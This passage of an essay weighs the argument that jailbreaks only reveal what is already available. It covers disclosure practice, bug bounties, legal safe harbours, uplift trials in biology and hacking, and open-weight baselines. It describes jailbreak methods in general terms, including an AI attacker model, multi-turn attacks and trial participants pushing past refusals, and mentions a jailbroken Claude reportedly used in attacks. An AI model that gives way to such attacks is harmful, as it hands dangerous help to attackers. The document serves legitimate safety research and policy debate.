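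The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new models with existing tools, which it says most current evaluations don't do systematically. It also warns that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm a model could eventually cause, because people may later weaken its safeguards through further training.

The choice of baseline can determine how much a jailbreak appears to add. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) describes research showing that extremists increasingly use uncensored models. A jailbroken commercial chatbot adds little compared with an uncensored model of similar ability. But this comparison can hide a growing danger. If each developer compares its jailbroken model only with other developers' models, every one of them can truthfully report that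 its own adds almost nothing, even if the models together add a great deal to what libraries and search engines provide. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, and an assessment of a jailbreak would be more informative if it used both other models and these older sources.

### What isn't in a book

Critics of the availability argument point out that books leave out much of the practical know-how needed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Matsakis that "tacit knowledge" from working in a laboratory is especially important in biology because the raw material is so fragile. History also suggests that a published design is far from enough to build a weapon. By 1997 the Department of Justice had counted about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, roughly half of which came with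 material from public sources, but it knew of nobody who had built a working nuclear weapon from published information.

This objection helps both sides. If people can't learn a skill from books, a library book on it does not show that they could do without a model. But a model may not be able to teach the skill either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made her point to explain why she thought people were overestimating the danger from AI. Which side is right depends on how much practical skill a model can put into words, such as by helping someone work out why a procedure failed. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm spent more than 150 hours testing Claude for dangerous biological information in 2023, told Matsakis that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. Controlled trials that compare people using a model with people using only the internet are better evidence than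 either expert's impression.

Another objection is that a model, unlike a book, can answer follow-up questions. Defenders of the availability argument can reply that people have long been able to put such questions to strangers online. In August 1996, for example, someone asked an internet newsgroup for a recipe for a military explosive and had a detailed formula the next day. An uncensored model will also answer such questions, and a jailbroken one may answer them wrongly. These replies only partly answer the objection. A person who asks strangers for help with a weapon has to find someone willing and knowledgeable, and one of them may call the police. A commercial chatbot is available at any hour and is often more capable than the free alternatives, although its developer may be monitoring the conversation.

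The argument is weakest for outputs that are not information. A fake sexual image of a real woman harms her even if thousands of similar images of other people exist, so their availability is no defence. A defender can still say that another tool could have made the same image. That claim is about the availability of tools and needs separate evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues found that newer tools had made a considerable difference.

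AI agents, which perform tasks on a computer or control a machine, raise a similar problem because a jailbroken agent can do the harm that a textbook only describes. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, describe an experiment in which other researchers jailbroke a robot dog controlled by a language model and caused it to do physical harm. The right comparison is with hiring a person or running existing software to do the same work, so cost, speed and scale matter more than whether the information is secret.

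In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues considered the real-world harm from jailbroken models "rather limited", but the first serious cases may have occurred by the end of that year. In December, Latent Space's hosts referred to Anthropic's recent disclosure that someone had used a jailbroken Claude to carry out real-world attacks.

### Whether one person can make both claims

Suppose a jailbreaker posts a chatbot's recipe for an illegal drug, says he has found a dangerous flaw, and then defends the post by saying the recipe is in any library. A critic can ask why the flaw is dangerous if the recipe is so easy to find. If the jailbreaker replies that the recipe is dangerous after all, the critic can ask why he posted it.

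He might be talking about different outputs on different occasions. Some jailbreaks produce rude song lyrics and others help with cyberattacks. He could consistently call one harmless and another dangerous, but he can't call the same output both.

He deliberately asked for a harmless recipe to show that the safeguards had failed. He says the same method would also produce far more harmful material.

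Whether a harmless output is evidence of a dangerous flaw depends on the scope of the jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would also unlock worse material, so a harmless output could be good evidence, but a narrow one might unlock only drug recipes. The inference is especially weak for models with a wide safety margin, because the user may have obtained only something that the developer blocked as a precaution. A locksmith who opens an empty safe can assume that the same lock would protect a full one, but an AI system may protect some subjects more strongly than others.

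One screenshot isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Anthropic's draft severity scale includes a score for breadth, based on how many distinct harmful tasks a technique unlocks. To establish breadth, the jailbreaker has to try the technique on several subjects, and some of the answers could be dangerous. Supporters of public red-teaming have proposed harmless test outputs, which would avoid this risk. Without them, the jailbreaker is usually asking people to trust a guess about what else the jailbreak would do.

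If his guess is right and the technique unlocks far worse material, publishing it is dangerous, however harmless his example is. The argument that a harmless example stands in for worse material can therefore justify looking for jailbreaks and demonstrating that they work, but it counts against posting the working prompt before the developer has fixed the vulnerability.

He could instead argue that the flaw is harmless today but will become dangerous in a more capable model, so it is better for everyone to learn about it now. Van hamme defends research on safeguards in a similar way. The argument works if the same weakness persists from one model to the next, which is uncertain. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings in which one AI model tried to jailbreak another. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker, and the researchers forecast that human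 jailbreakers will become less effective as models improve. They also found that more capable models were better attackers, so a model that resists people today may not resist the AI systems that attack it later.

Someone who thinks safeguards are worthless can publish harmless outputs without contradicting himself, but only if he stops claiming to find dangerous flaws so that developers can fix them.

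A jailbreaker who wants the model fixed can publish the harmless output and keep the technique secret. Outsiders could not then check how broad the jailbreak was, unless he gave the technique to the developer or to someone else they trusted.

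## The case for finding jailbreaks but reporting them privately

Someone can agree that outsiders find flaws companies miss and still object to posting those flaws online, because anyone can copy a working prompt while the developer is still designing and testing a fix. On this view, people should attack AI models as hard as they can, report what they find to the developer, and publish no working jailbreak until the developer has fixed the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold roughly this position.

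The case for private reporting depends on companies acting on the reports. If a company ignores one, the jailbreak still works, other people may find it independently, and the public doesn't know about it.

### Techniques and outputs as information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. With a jailbreak, both the technique and the output could be hazardous information.

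The hazard of an output depends on whether readers could have learned the same thing elsewhere and whether it is correct. A false recipe for a poison isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, although it might injure the person who tries it. Publishing an output also gives readers the answer to only one question.

A jailbreak technique is hazardous even if it contains no dangerous facts, because other people can use it to get answers to questions the publisher can't foresee. The risk is greater if the technique works on many subjects, and smaller if attackers would soon have found it anyway.

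A jailbreak's technique and its output can carry different risks. Suppose a student posts a harmless rude poem together with the new universal prompt that produced it. The prompt may still be dangerous. Someone else might use a well-known trick to obtain a working attack on a hospital's software. Posting the trick would add almost nothing to what is public, but posting the attack could be disastrous.

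A jailbreak technique loses most of its usefulness to attackers once every affected developer has blocked it, so it makes sense to delay publication until then. An accurate weapon recipe is just as dangerous after the models are fixed. For open-weight models, even the technique may never become safe to publish, because people can keep running old copies.

### How private reporting works

After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of flaws. Security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks there for the company to review. Anthropic also uses HackerOne for an older bounty on biological threats, and the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* show in more detail what a participant agrees to:

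1. The researcher applies. Anthropic considers applications as they arrive and invites the people it accepts.
2. The researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement.
3. Anthropic provides free access to a copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version, and a set of harmful questions about biology. The researcher may use this access only for authorised red-teaming.
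4. The researcher looks for one technique that produces detailed answers across a wide range of questions, and can submit a report at any time.
5. Anthropic grades how detailed and accurate the answers are. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and it alone decides whether the answers revealed enough harmful information to qualify.
6. The researcher may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one the company has already fixed.

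Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 in an earlier round to $25,000 in the round announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In both rounds, researchers attacked safeguards that the company had not yet released. This let them look for flaws before the public had access to them, which people who only attack public models can't do.

OpenAI's terms are similar. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those the company accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the previous round, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, OpenAI invited people from a vetted list and considered new applicants. Participants had to find one prompt that would get answers to all five of the company's questions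 in a new chat without triggering moderation. Their non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

These biology bounties leave out most of the jailbreaks people post online. Someone who finds a narrow jailbreak, or one that helps only with fraud, can't claim the reward. People outside the programmes can still report some flaws. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and the company accepts others by email. It does not pay for them under its public security bounty, which covers flaws in its code and infrastructure.

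OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it launched in March 2026. It says it won't pay for one that gets a model to use rude language or return information "easily findable via search engines". Here OpenAI is using the availability argument to decide which reports to pay for. It may consider other flaws if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them. The programme covers prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time. A company can reasonably prefer reports it can act on, but people have little reason under such a rule to report a general weakness that nobody knows how to fix.

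Reporting is harder when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to send a separate report to each organisation affected, so a careful researcher may have to deal with half a dozen companies. Some researchers use an intermediary instead. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN in 2024 to reward people who report flaws in AI models. One jailbreak listed by 0DIN affected models from seven companies. According to 0DIN, it was disclosed in March 2025 and published that July.

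0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 61 published reports and 601 hidden ones, and 0DIN advertises that customers get "hundreds of days of early access" to them. The models' makers also receive the reports and use them to write fixes. But 0DIN's customers learn about a flaw long before ordinary users do, so the safety of this arrangement depends partly on how carefully 0DIN chooses its customers.

### What researchers publish and what they hold back

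Researchers who study jailbreaks have a harder decision about what to disclose than people who submit them for a bounty, because other scientists can't check a result without evidence. MLCommons, which develops standard tests for AI, has published a benchmark with unusually detailed disclosure rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts on 11 subjects, first as written and then altered by known jailbreak techniques. The altered prompts raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

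They published the following:

- an overall grade for each model and the change in its safety under attack
- results for each subject and each broad category of attack, combined across all the models
- the rules for judging answers and the error rate of their automated judge

They withheld the altered prompts, the code and the names of the techniques within each category. Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions, and one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed how the attacks were implemented.

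One reason for this secrecy was to prevent misuse. Another was that a developer could train a model on published test prompts and earn a better score without making the model much harder to jailbreak. The second reason would apply even if the information those prompts sought were already public.

To decide what to release, Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm from each item, instead of the harm they would typically expect. They assumed that they could never take anything back. For each subject they asked:

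- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful purpose
- whether attackers mainly lack information or mainly lack materials
- how skilled the people likely to use it are

The question about materials serves much the same purpose as a baseline. If would-be attackers already know the recipe but can't buy an ingredient, another copy of the recipe won't help them much. Maple and colleagues were especially careful with weapons of mass destruction, where specialised knowledge is a major obstacle. They don't expect ever to publish individual models' results on that subject.

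Maple and colleagues reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation, even though such content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to abuse. The researchers expect to publish these results once they can properly calculate margins of error. They could not yet do so because the benchmark had just 24 prompts per subject and its automated judge made more mistakes than they wanted. A general rule such as "publish nothing on the most harmful subjects" could therefore keep useful results from the people who protect victims.

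MLCommons' rules make its results harder to check. Other widely used benchmarks release their prompts and judging systems so that anyone can repeat the tests, and JailbreakBench requires people who submit attacks to do the same. Readers of the MLCommons results have to trust the organisation or qualify for access. Because all eight models are open-weight, the prompts may never become safe to release.

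A researcher working alone has to make these decisions without a committee. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained an AI model to attack others and tested it on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacker pursued five harmful objectives against each model, in conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The attacker tried each objective only once per model, so the results are weak evidence of which model is safest.

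Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help attackers without helping research much. He also withheld two of the objectives. But he did not notify any of the three companies before publishing. He reasoned that the successful attacks used general approaches already described in the literature and so revealed no new technical flaw.

This applies the availability argument to techniques, where it has the same weakness as it does for outputs, because knowing that an approach exists is different from having wording that works today. Owiredu-Ashley relied on that difference when he withheld the prompts from the public. By the same reasoning, the companies could have learned something new from the prompts, and sending them privately would have given attackers nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's findings support this, since some leading models they describe were still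 vulnerable to simple techniques that had been public for some time.

He also released the attacking model. People who can run it can generate their own prompts, even without his. Anyone deciding what to withhold therefore has to consider the tools as well as the text they produced.

### Findings that never come out

Schneier argued that private reporting of software flaws works because the researcher can still threaten to publish. A jailbreaker who signs one of the bounty agreements can no longer make that threat. Anthropic's biology programme sets no date after which participants may publish, and they remain bound by the agreement even after the flaw is fixed. If the company leaves a flaw unfixed for a year, the participant can complain to the company but can't share the details with anyone else.

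Anthropic's rules for ordinary software flaws are more generous. In its security policy, the company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks them only to coordinate the timing. But they must wait for the company's written confirmation before they mention a flaw to anyone, and the policy gives no timeframe for that.

There is a reasonable case for keeping jailbreaks secret longer than software flaws. A blocked jailbreak may work again after small changes, so publishing the old prompt could give attackers a good starting point. This justifies keeping some prompts private for a long time, but not withholding how many jailbreaks people found, how serious they were or how long the repairs took, because a company could publish those facts without revealing any prompts.

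Without participation figures, outsiders can't tell whether a bounty attracted few reports because the model is hard to jailbreak or because few people took part. Under the terms of Anthropic's biology bounty, the company may also publish the data that participants submit, while participants need permission to discuss it.

Companies also decide which flaws qualify for rewards. A tester may care about harassment or fraud, but the large rewards are for biology. When a company offers no reward, a report may get no useful answer, as Barton-Cooper found when he wrote to xAI. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports under its security bounty within three working days, but that programme doesn't cover jailbreaks.

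These objections are mostly to the terms companies have chosen. A fairer programme could allow publication after a fixed period unless an independent reviewer agreed that publishing was still dangerous. It could also release basic statistics and accept reports about more kinds of harm. These changes would somewhat reduce the companies' control, so they may not make them without pressure from researchers, customers or governments.

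### The law on testing without permission

Someone who joins a bounty has the company's permission to attack its model. Testing without permission usually breaks the company's terms of service, and the tester risks a lawsuit as well as a closed account. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared these restrictions to social media companies' use of their terms to keep out researchers and journalists. They thought AI companies had even more control, because most people need an account to use a leading model and outsiders can't see its responses to other users.

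They described several effects they and their colleagues had noticed. Some researchers shared findings only with close contacts, so other people couldn't reproduce the work. Researchers also had reason to study safer but less important problems. Access programmes seemed to favour people who already knew someone at the company, and others might never hear back. These observations came from informal discussions, so they don't show how common the problems were.

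Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises:

- A legal safe harbour: the company won't sue people for good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules.
- A technical safe harbour: the company won't suspend their accounts for it. Universities or non-profits could decide which researchers qualify, or the company could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

The second promise matters because a researcher can lose access without being sued. Under either promise, researchers would have to follow disclosure rules, and someone who posted a dangerous prompt an hour after finding it might not be protected.

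In 2025 Longpre and other researchers followed this with a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems. They wanted a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and protect the people who make them, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone affected. The shared system would help with jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, because the finder could report each one just once.

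US law gives testers only partial protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. As Longpre and colleagues quote it, the definition requires testers to avoid harming anyone and to use what they learn "primarily to promote security or safety". A private report to the developer fits that definition much better than a working prompt posted for an audience. But the policy is about security flaws, and it isn't clear that persuading a chatbot to write something harmful always counts as finding one. The policy also doesn't stop a company from closing a tester's account or suing.

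Researchers also worried that section 1201 of US copyright law, which restricts people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, might apply to tests of AI models, so they asked for an exemption. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend one. It recognised that the research was important, but concluded that the problems researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Companies' terms of service therefore remained the main obstacle.

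Some companies now offer their own safe harbour. In its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic promised not to take legal action against people who research and disclose flaws in good faith under its rules. The company itself decides whether someone has acted in good faith. It's also unclear whether the promise covers the testing needed to find a jailbreak, because the policy excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to report them by email. HackerOne has a separate label for programmes with a safe harbour for AI research. That field was blank in its record of Anthropic's policy, though this might mean only that nobody had filled it in.

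Testers may have to join a private bounty and accept its secrecy to get clear permission. Those who stay free to publish take on more legal risk and usually earn nothing.

### Pliny's refusal and his later decision

Pliny had objections of this kind when he declined to enter an Anthropic challenge with a $30,000 bounty. The notes to his Latent Space interview mention interface bugs, judging failures, changing criteria for success, and his demand that the company release the data. This is only his side, but if the complaints are accurate, Anthropic could have addressed the first three by running the challenge better.

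The two sides disagree more deeply about his demand for open data. The company could address some of each side's concerns by publishing older attempts once they no longer helped attackers, but it would be hard to decide when that was.

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced that he was withholding a universal jailbreak for a disclosure period. He added that he didn't think publishing it would make the world more dangerous, so his decision is weak evidence that the jailbreak was a serious threat. But it shows that a person can accept a delay while still believing in openness and doubting that jailbreaks do much harm.

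Not knowing whether a jailbreak is dangerous is a good enough reason to delay publishing it. If Pliny waits and the jailbreak turns out to be harmless, other researchers lose some time, but if he publishes at once and it turns out to be dangerous, he cannot take the prompt back. This reasoning is strongest for a short delay with an end date, because while a jailbreak stays private, customers and governments may rely on safeguards that its finder knows how to defeat.

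## Whether a model adds to what a search engine gives

The danger of a jailbreak like the one Pliny withheld depends on what it would let people do that they couldn't do already. Old manuals and expert opinions give only indirect evidence of this. Researchers can test it more directly with an uplift trial, in which some people use a model, others have only the internet, and everyone attempts the same work.

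### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps people repair old tractors. They recruit 200 people with no mechanical training and randomly assign half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus a chatbot. Everyone gets an engine with the same fault and the same number of hours to fix it. A mechanic who doesn't know which group anyone was in then checks the engines. If 20 people succeed with the internet alone and 40 succeed with the chatbot, the chatbot has doubled the success rate. If 20 succeed in each group, the chatbot didn't improve on the manuals and videos already online.

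Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may be keener or more skilled than those who don't. Blind scoring stops the mechanic from favouring the group he expects to do better.

This comparison is the most direct test of the availability argument, because the internet-only group shows what similar people can do without the model. Other kinds of evidence, including the Las Vegas case, have no such group. A benchmark, for example, measures what a model knows, but not whether a person could have found the same answers online.

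Most uplift trials don't involve jailbreaks. In several, researchers instead switched off some of the models' safeguards. The results of those trials are roughly what an attacker could expect from a jailbreak that always works and doesn't make the answers less accurate, as real jailbreaks sometimes do.

In a 2023 RAND exercise, researchers found no significant difference between the biological attack plans that teams wrote with a model and those that teams wrote with the internet alone. In OpenAI's trial of 100 biology experts and students, published in January 2024, those who used GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

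### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, alternated between the internet alone and the internet plus models, so the researchers could compare each person's work under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those in the model condition could switch between several leading models from mid-2025.

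Accuracy rose from about 5% without a model to over 17% with one, so most answers were still wrong. The odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, were 4.16 times as high with a model (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices with models beat experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two groups. On a virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts scored 22.2% and novices without models scored 5.1%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

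The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On one set of laboratory questions, a model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices using models scored 42.2%. People who are better at using models might therefore gain more than these novices did.

The models gave no advantage on one set of tasks, where novices scored 53.4% with a model and 58.2% without one. This result is somewhat unreliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But Zhang and colleagues had also given everyone the published paper that described the relevant method, and they suspect that the models didn't help because people no longer had to find the right source. If so, part of a model's value is in finding published information that a layperson wouldn't know to look for. Their analysis of the written answers suggests that the models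 also helped people correct major errors.

The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models had little difficulty getting dual-use information, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an AI system read what participants had written and counted those who gave no indication of difficulty. That would include anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Still, the novices could hardly have gained so much if safeguards had blocked most of their questions. Many of them may not have needed a jailbreak, in which case publishing one would have added little.

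### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether this ability would help a novice do laboratory work, as a researcher explained in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models.

He and his colleagues ran an eight-week trial that summer to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had no safety classifiers.

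Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that imitated stages of making a virus, using a harmless one. Staff gave them safety training but no technical help. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from different groups together, so the assessors couldn't tell who had used a model.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

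The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make a very large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one.

There were some signs that models helped moderately. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

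Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and participants who used them more did no better in the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This slightly supports Zuckerberg's remark about YouTube, although these participants used it to learn ordinary laboratory techniques, not how to make anthrax.

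### Why both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could answer questions, and Hong and colleagues measured whether they could do the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes the same distinction on the grounds that an untrained person often lacks skill rather than knowledge.

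Safeguards don't explain the difference. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers and still found less benefit than Zhang and colleagues, whose models had safeguards in place.

A novice who gets a good written plan from a jailbroken model may still fail in the laboratory, but someone with practical skills could get more out of the same plan. Neither trial tested such people in a laboratory, so the results for novices are weak evidence of how much a jailbreak would help a trained biologist.

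Both trials also used models from 2025. Newer models may give better instructions, and people may have become better at using them.

### What newer models add

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compared non-experts who used models with a group that had only the internet. Both groups had to write a laboratory protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the people with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is close to Zhang and colleagues' result.

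The institute has also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they use a model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This counts as uplift only if novices do worse without a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, a few people completed the core tasks using only the internet.

Anthropic tests its models for uplift before release and describes the results in documents called system cards. In April 2026, it reported a trial with biologists who had PhD-level training but no experience with weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult procedure already in the scientific literature. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

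The biologists who used the model wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for another group that used the older Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody produced a complete protocol, the groups were small, and the trial covered only written work. The result is still some evidence against the argument that jailbreaks only reveal what is already freely available, because the procedure was already public and the model still helped trained biologists write it up.

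In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also reports that the model gave non-experts significant uplift on chemical weapons tasks compared with a group that had only the internet. In a separate biology exercise, non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all of their plans had critical gaps. The biology result is weaker evidence because people can misjudge how much a model has helped them.

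Anthropic also asks experts to rate its models' help with weapons on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means "no useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search", which is almost exactly what the availability argument claims. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers insights few experts could provide. In September 2026, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0.

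Such ratings are less reliable than a trial, as the disagreement between the chemists suggests. But the red-teamers' feedback may help explain why experts and novices benefit differently. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Some of the quantities the model gave were guesses. A novice who jailbreaks such a model gets the same answers as an expert but is less able to tell which are wrong.

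### Hacking

In hacking, a model can often do the work itself, so a user's lack of practical skill matters less than in biology. The evidence has also changed faster.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK institute between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use leading 2025 models, and the rest could not. Both groups attempted three simulated multi-step attacks.

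Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the success rate with a model was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technically trained people. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without a model. The safeguards slowed some people down. Half of the people with models met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three further messages to get past one.

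Aguirre and colleagues published these results in May 2026, but newer models had already surpassed them. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had solved the same challenges using publicly available models. It took less than an hour on each and cost less than $20 in total.

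The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. Human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours, even with a chatbot's help. Sperisen and colleagues did not run a second randomised trial, but comparison with the human results suggests that a novice with a 2026 agent could do far more than a novice with a search engine.

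The challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, so real systems may be harder to break into. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The agent solved the challenges without a jailbreak, so anyone who could install the agent already had that capability. These results therefore don't show that a jailbreak would have helped. A jailbreak would matter more for attacks that are too difficult for public models or that their safeguards block.

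### When the baseline includes open-weight models

The trials above compared people using models with people who had no model. This shows what models add to the internet, but not what a jailbreak adds, because an attacker who can't jailbreak one model may be able to download another. To measure that, researchers would have to give the comparison group a capable open-weight model, which none of these trials did.

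Tests of models working alone give some idea of the answer. In July 2026, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They compared it with the leading closed models, whose weights are not public, after turning off those models' system-level safeguards. The difference in performance is therefore roughly what an attacker who already had Kimi K3 would gain from a perfect jailbreak of a closed model.

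CAISI (2026) found a large gap between the best closed models and Kimi K3. In 41 tasks, models tried to exploit flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models gained the most serious level of control in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the best closed models reached an average of 28.5 out of 32 steps, and Kimi K3 reached 17. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from trying, so an attacker would not have needed to jailbreak it.

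Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material about cyberattacks from its training because it didn't want to extend what freely available models could do. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, these were the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
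|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. It scored slightly below DeepSeek's rival model, which it would have beaten without the cuts. Moonshot could therefore say that, on this test, its release added nothing to what the best open-weight model could already do.

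The baseline can rise quickly in this way. Suppose a jailbroken closed model would have solved 90% of the tasks on Moonshot's test. That is almost 57 percentage points more than Kimi K3 solved, but only 9 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker who can use K3.1 Pro has less need for the jailbroken model, even though that model is as dangerous as before.

The baseline rarely falls, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. UK AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025. If the gap stays about the same, jailbreaking the best closed model gives an attacker a temporary lead over people who use open models. A few months could still be enough to do serious damage, especially if defenders need that time to fix their software.

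### "Another model will do it" and "it is in a textbook"

People often use the textbook argument and the argument that another model will do it interchangeably. But someone who points to another model has partly given up the textbook argument, and no longer has to claim that a library or search engine is just as good.

The argument about other models also applies to tasks that a model carries out, such as searching a company's network for software flaws. An open-weight agent can attempt such a search, so it is a much closer substitute for a jailbroken commercial agent than any book is.

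The argument is strongest when the other model is open-weight, with similar abilities and weak safeguards. If the other model is closed and the attacker would have to jailbreak it too, the argument depends on a second jailbreak being available, and its developer might block that one as well. If the other model is less capable, the jailbreak still gives the attacker the extra abilities of the jailbroken model.

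The two arguments also have different implications for policy. An AI company can't do much to keep an answer from people if it is just as easy to get and use from a textbook. But if the answer is available only from other models, developers still have some control over how available it will be in the future. Moonshot used some of that control when it removed material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

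### Where the availability claim holds

For drugs and simple explosives, the claim is fairly strong when it comes to finding instructions. The Department of Justice found in 1997 that bomb-making instructions were easy to get. None of the trials above tested whether a model makes novices more likely to succeed at making either. Anthropic's chemistry result is a reason not to assume that models add nothing, although it concerned much more ambitious weapons. An open-weight model without safeguards could probably answer many of the same questions, so jailbreaking a commercial chatbot may add little here.

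In biology, models help with written work more than a search engine alone does. They helped novices answer questions and write protocols, and they also helped trained biologists. The best trial of novices doing laboratory work found no significant uplift, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. These trials did not test how much models help skilled people in the laboratory, or what advantage a jailbroken closed model has over an open-weight one.

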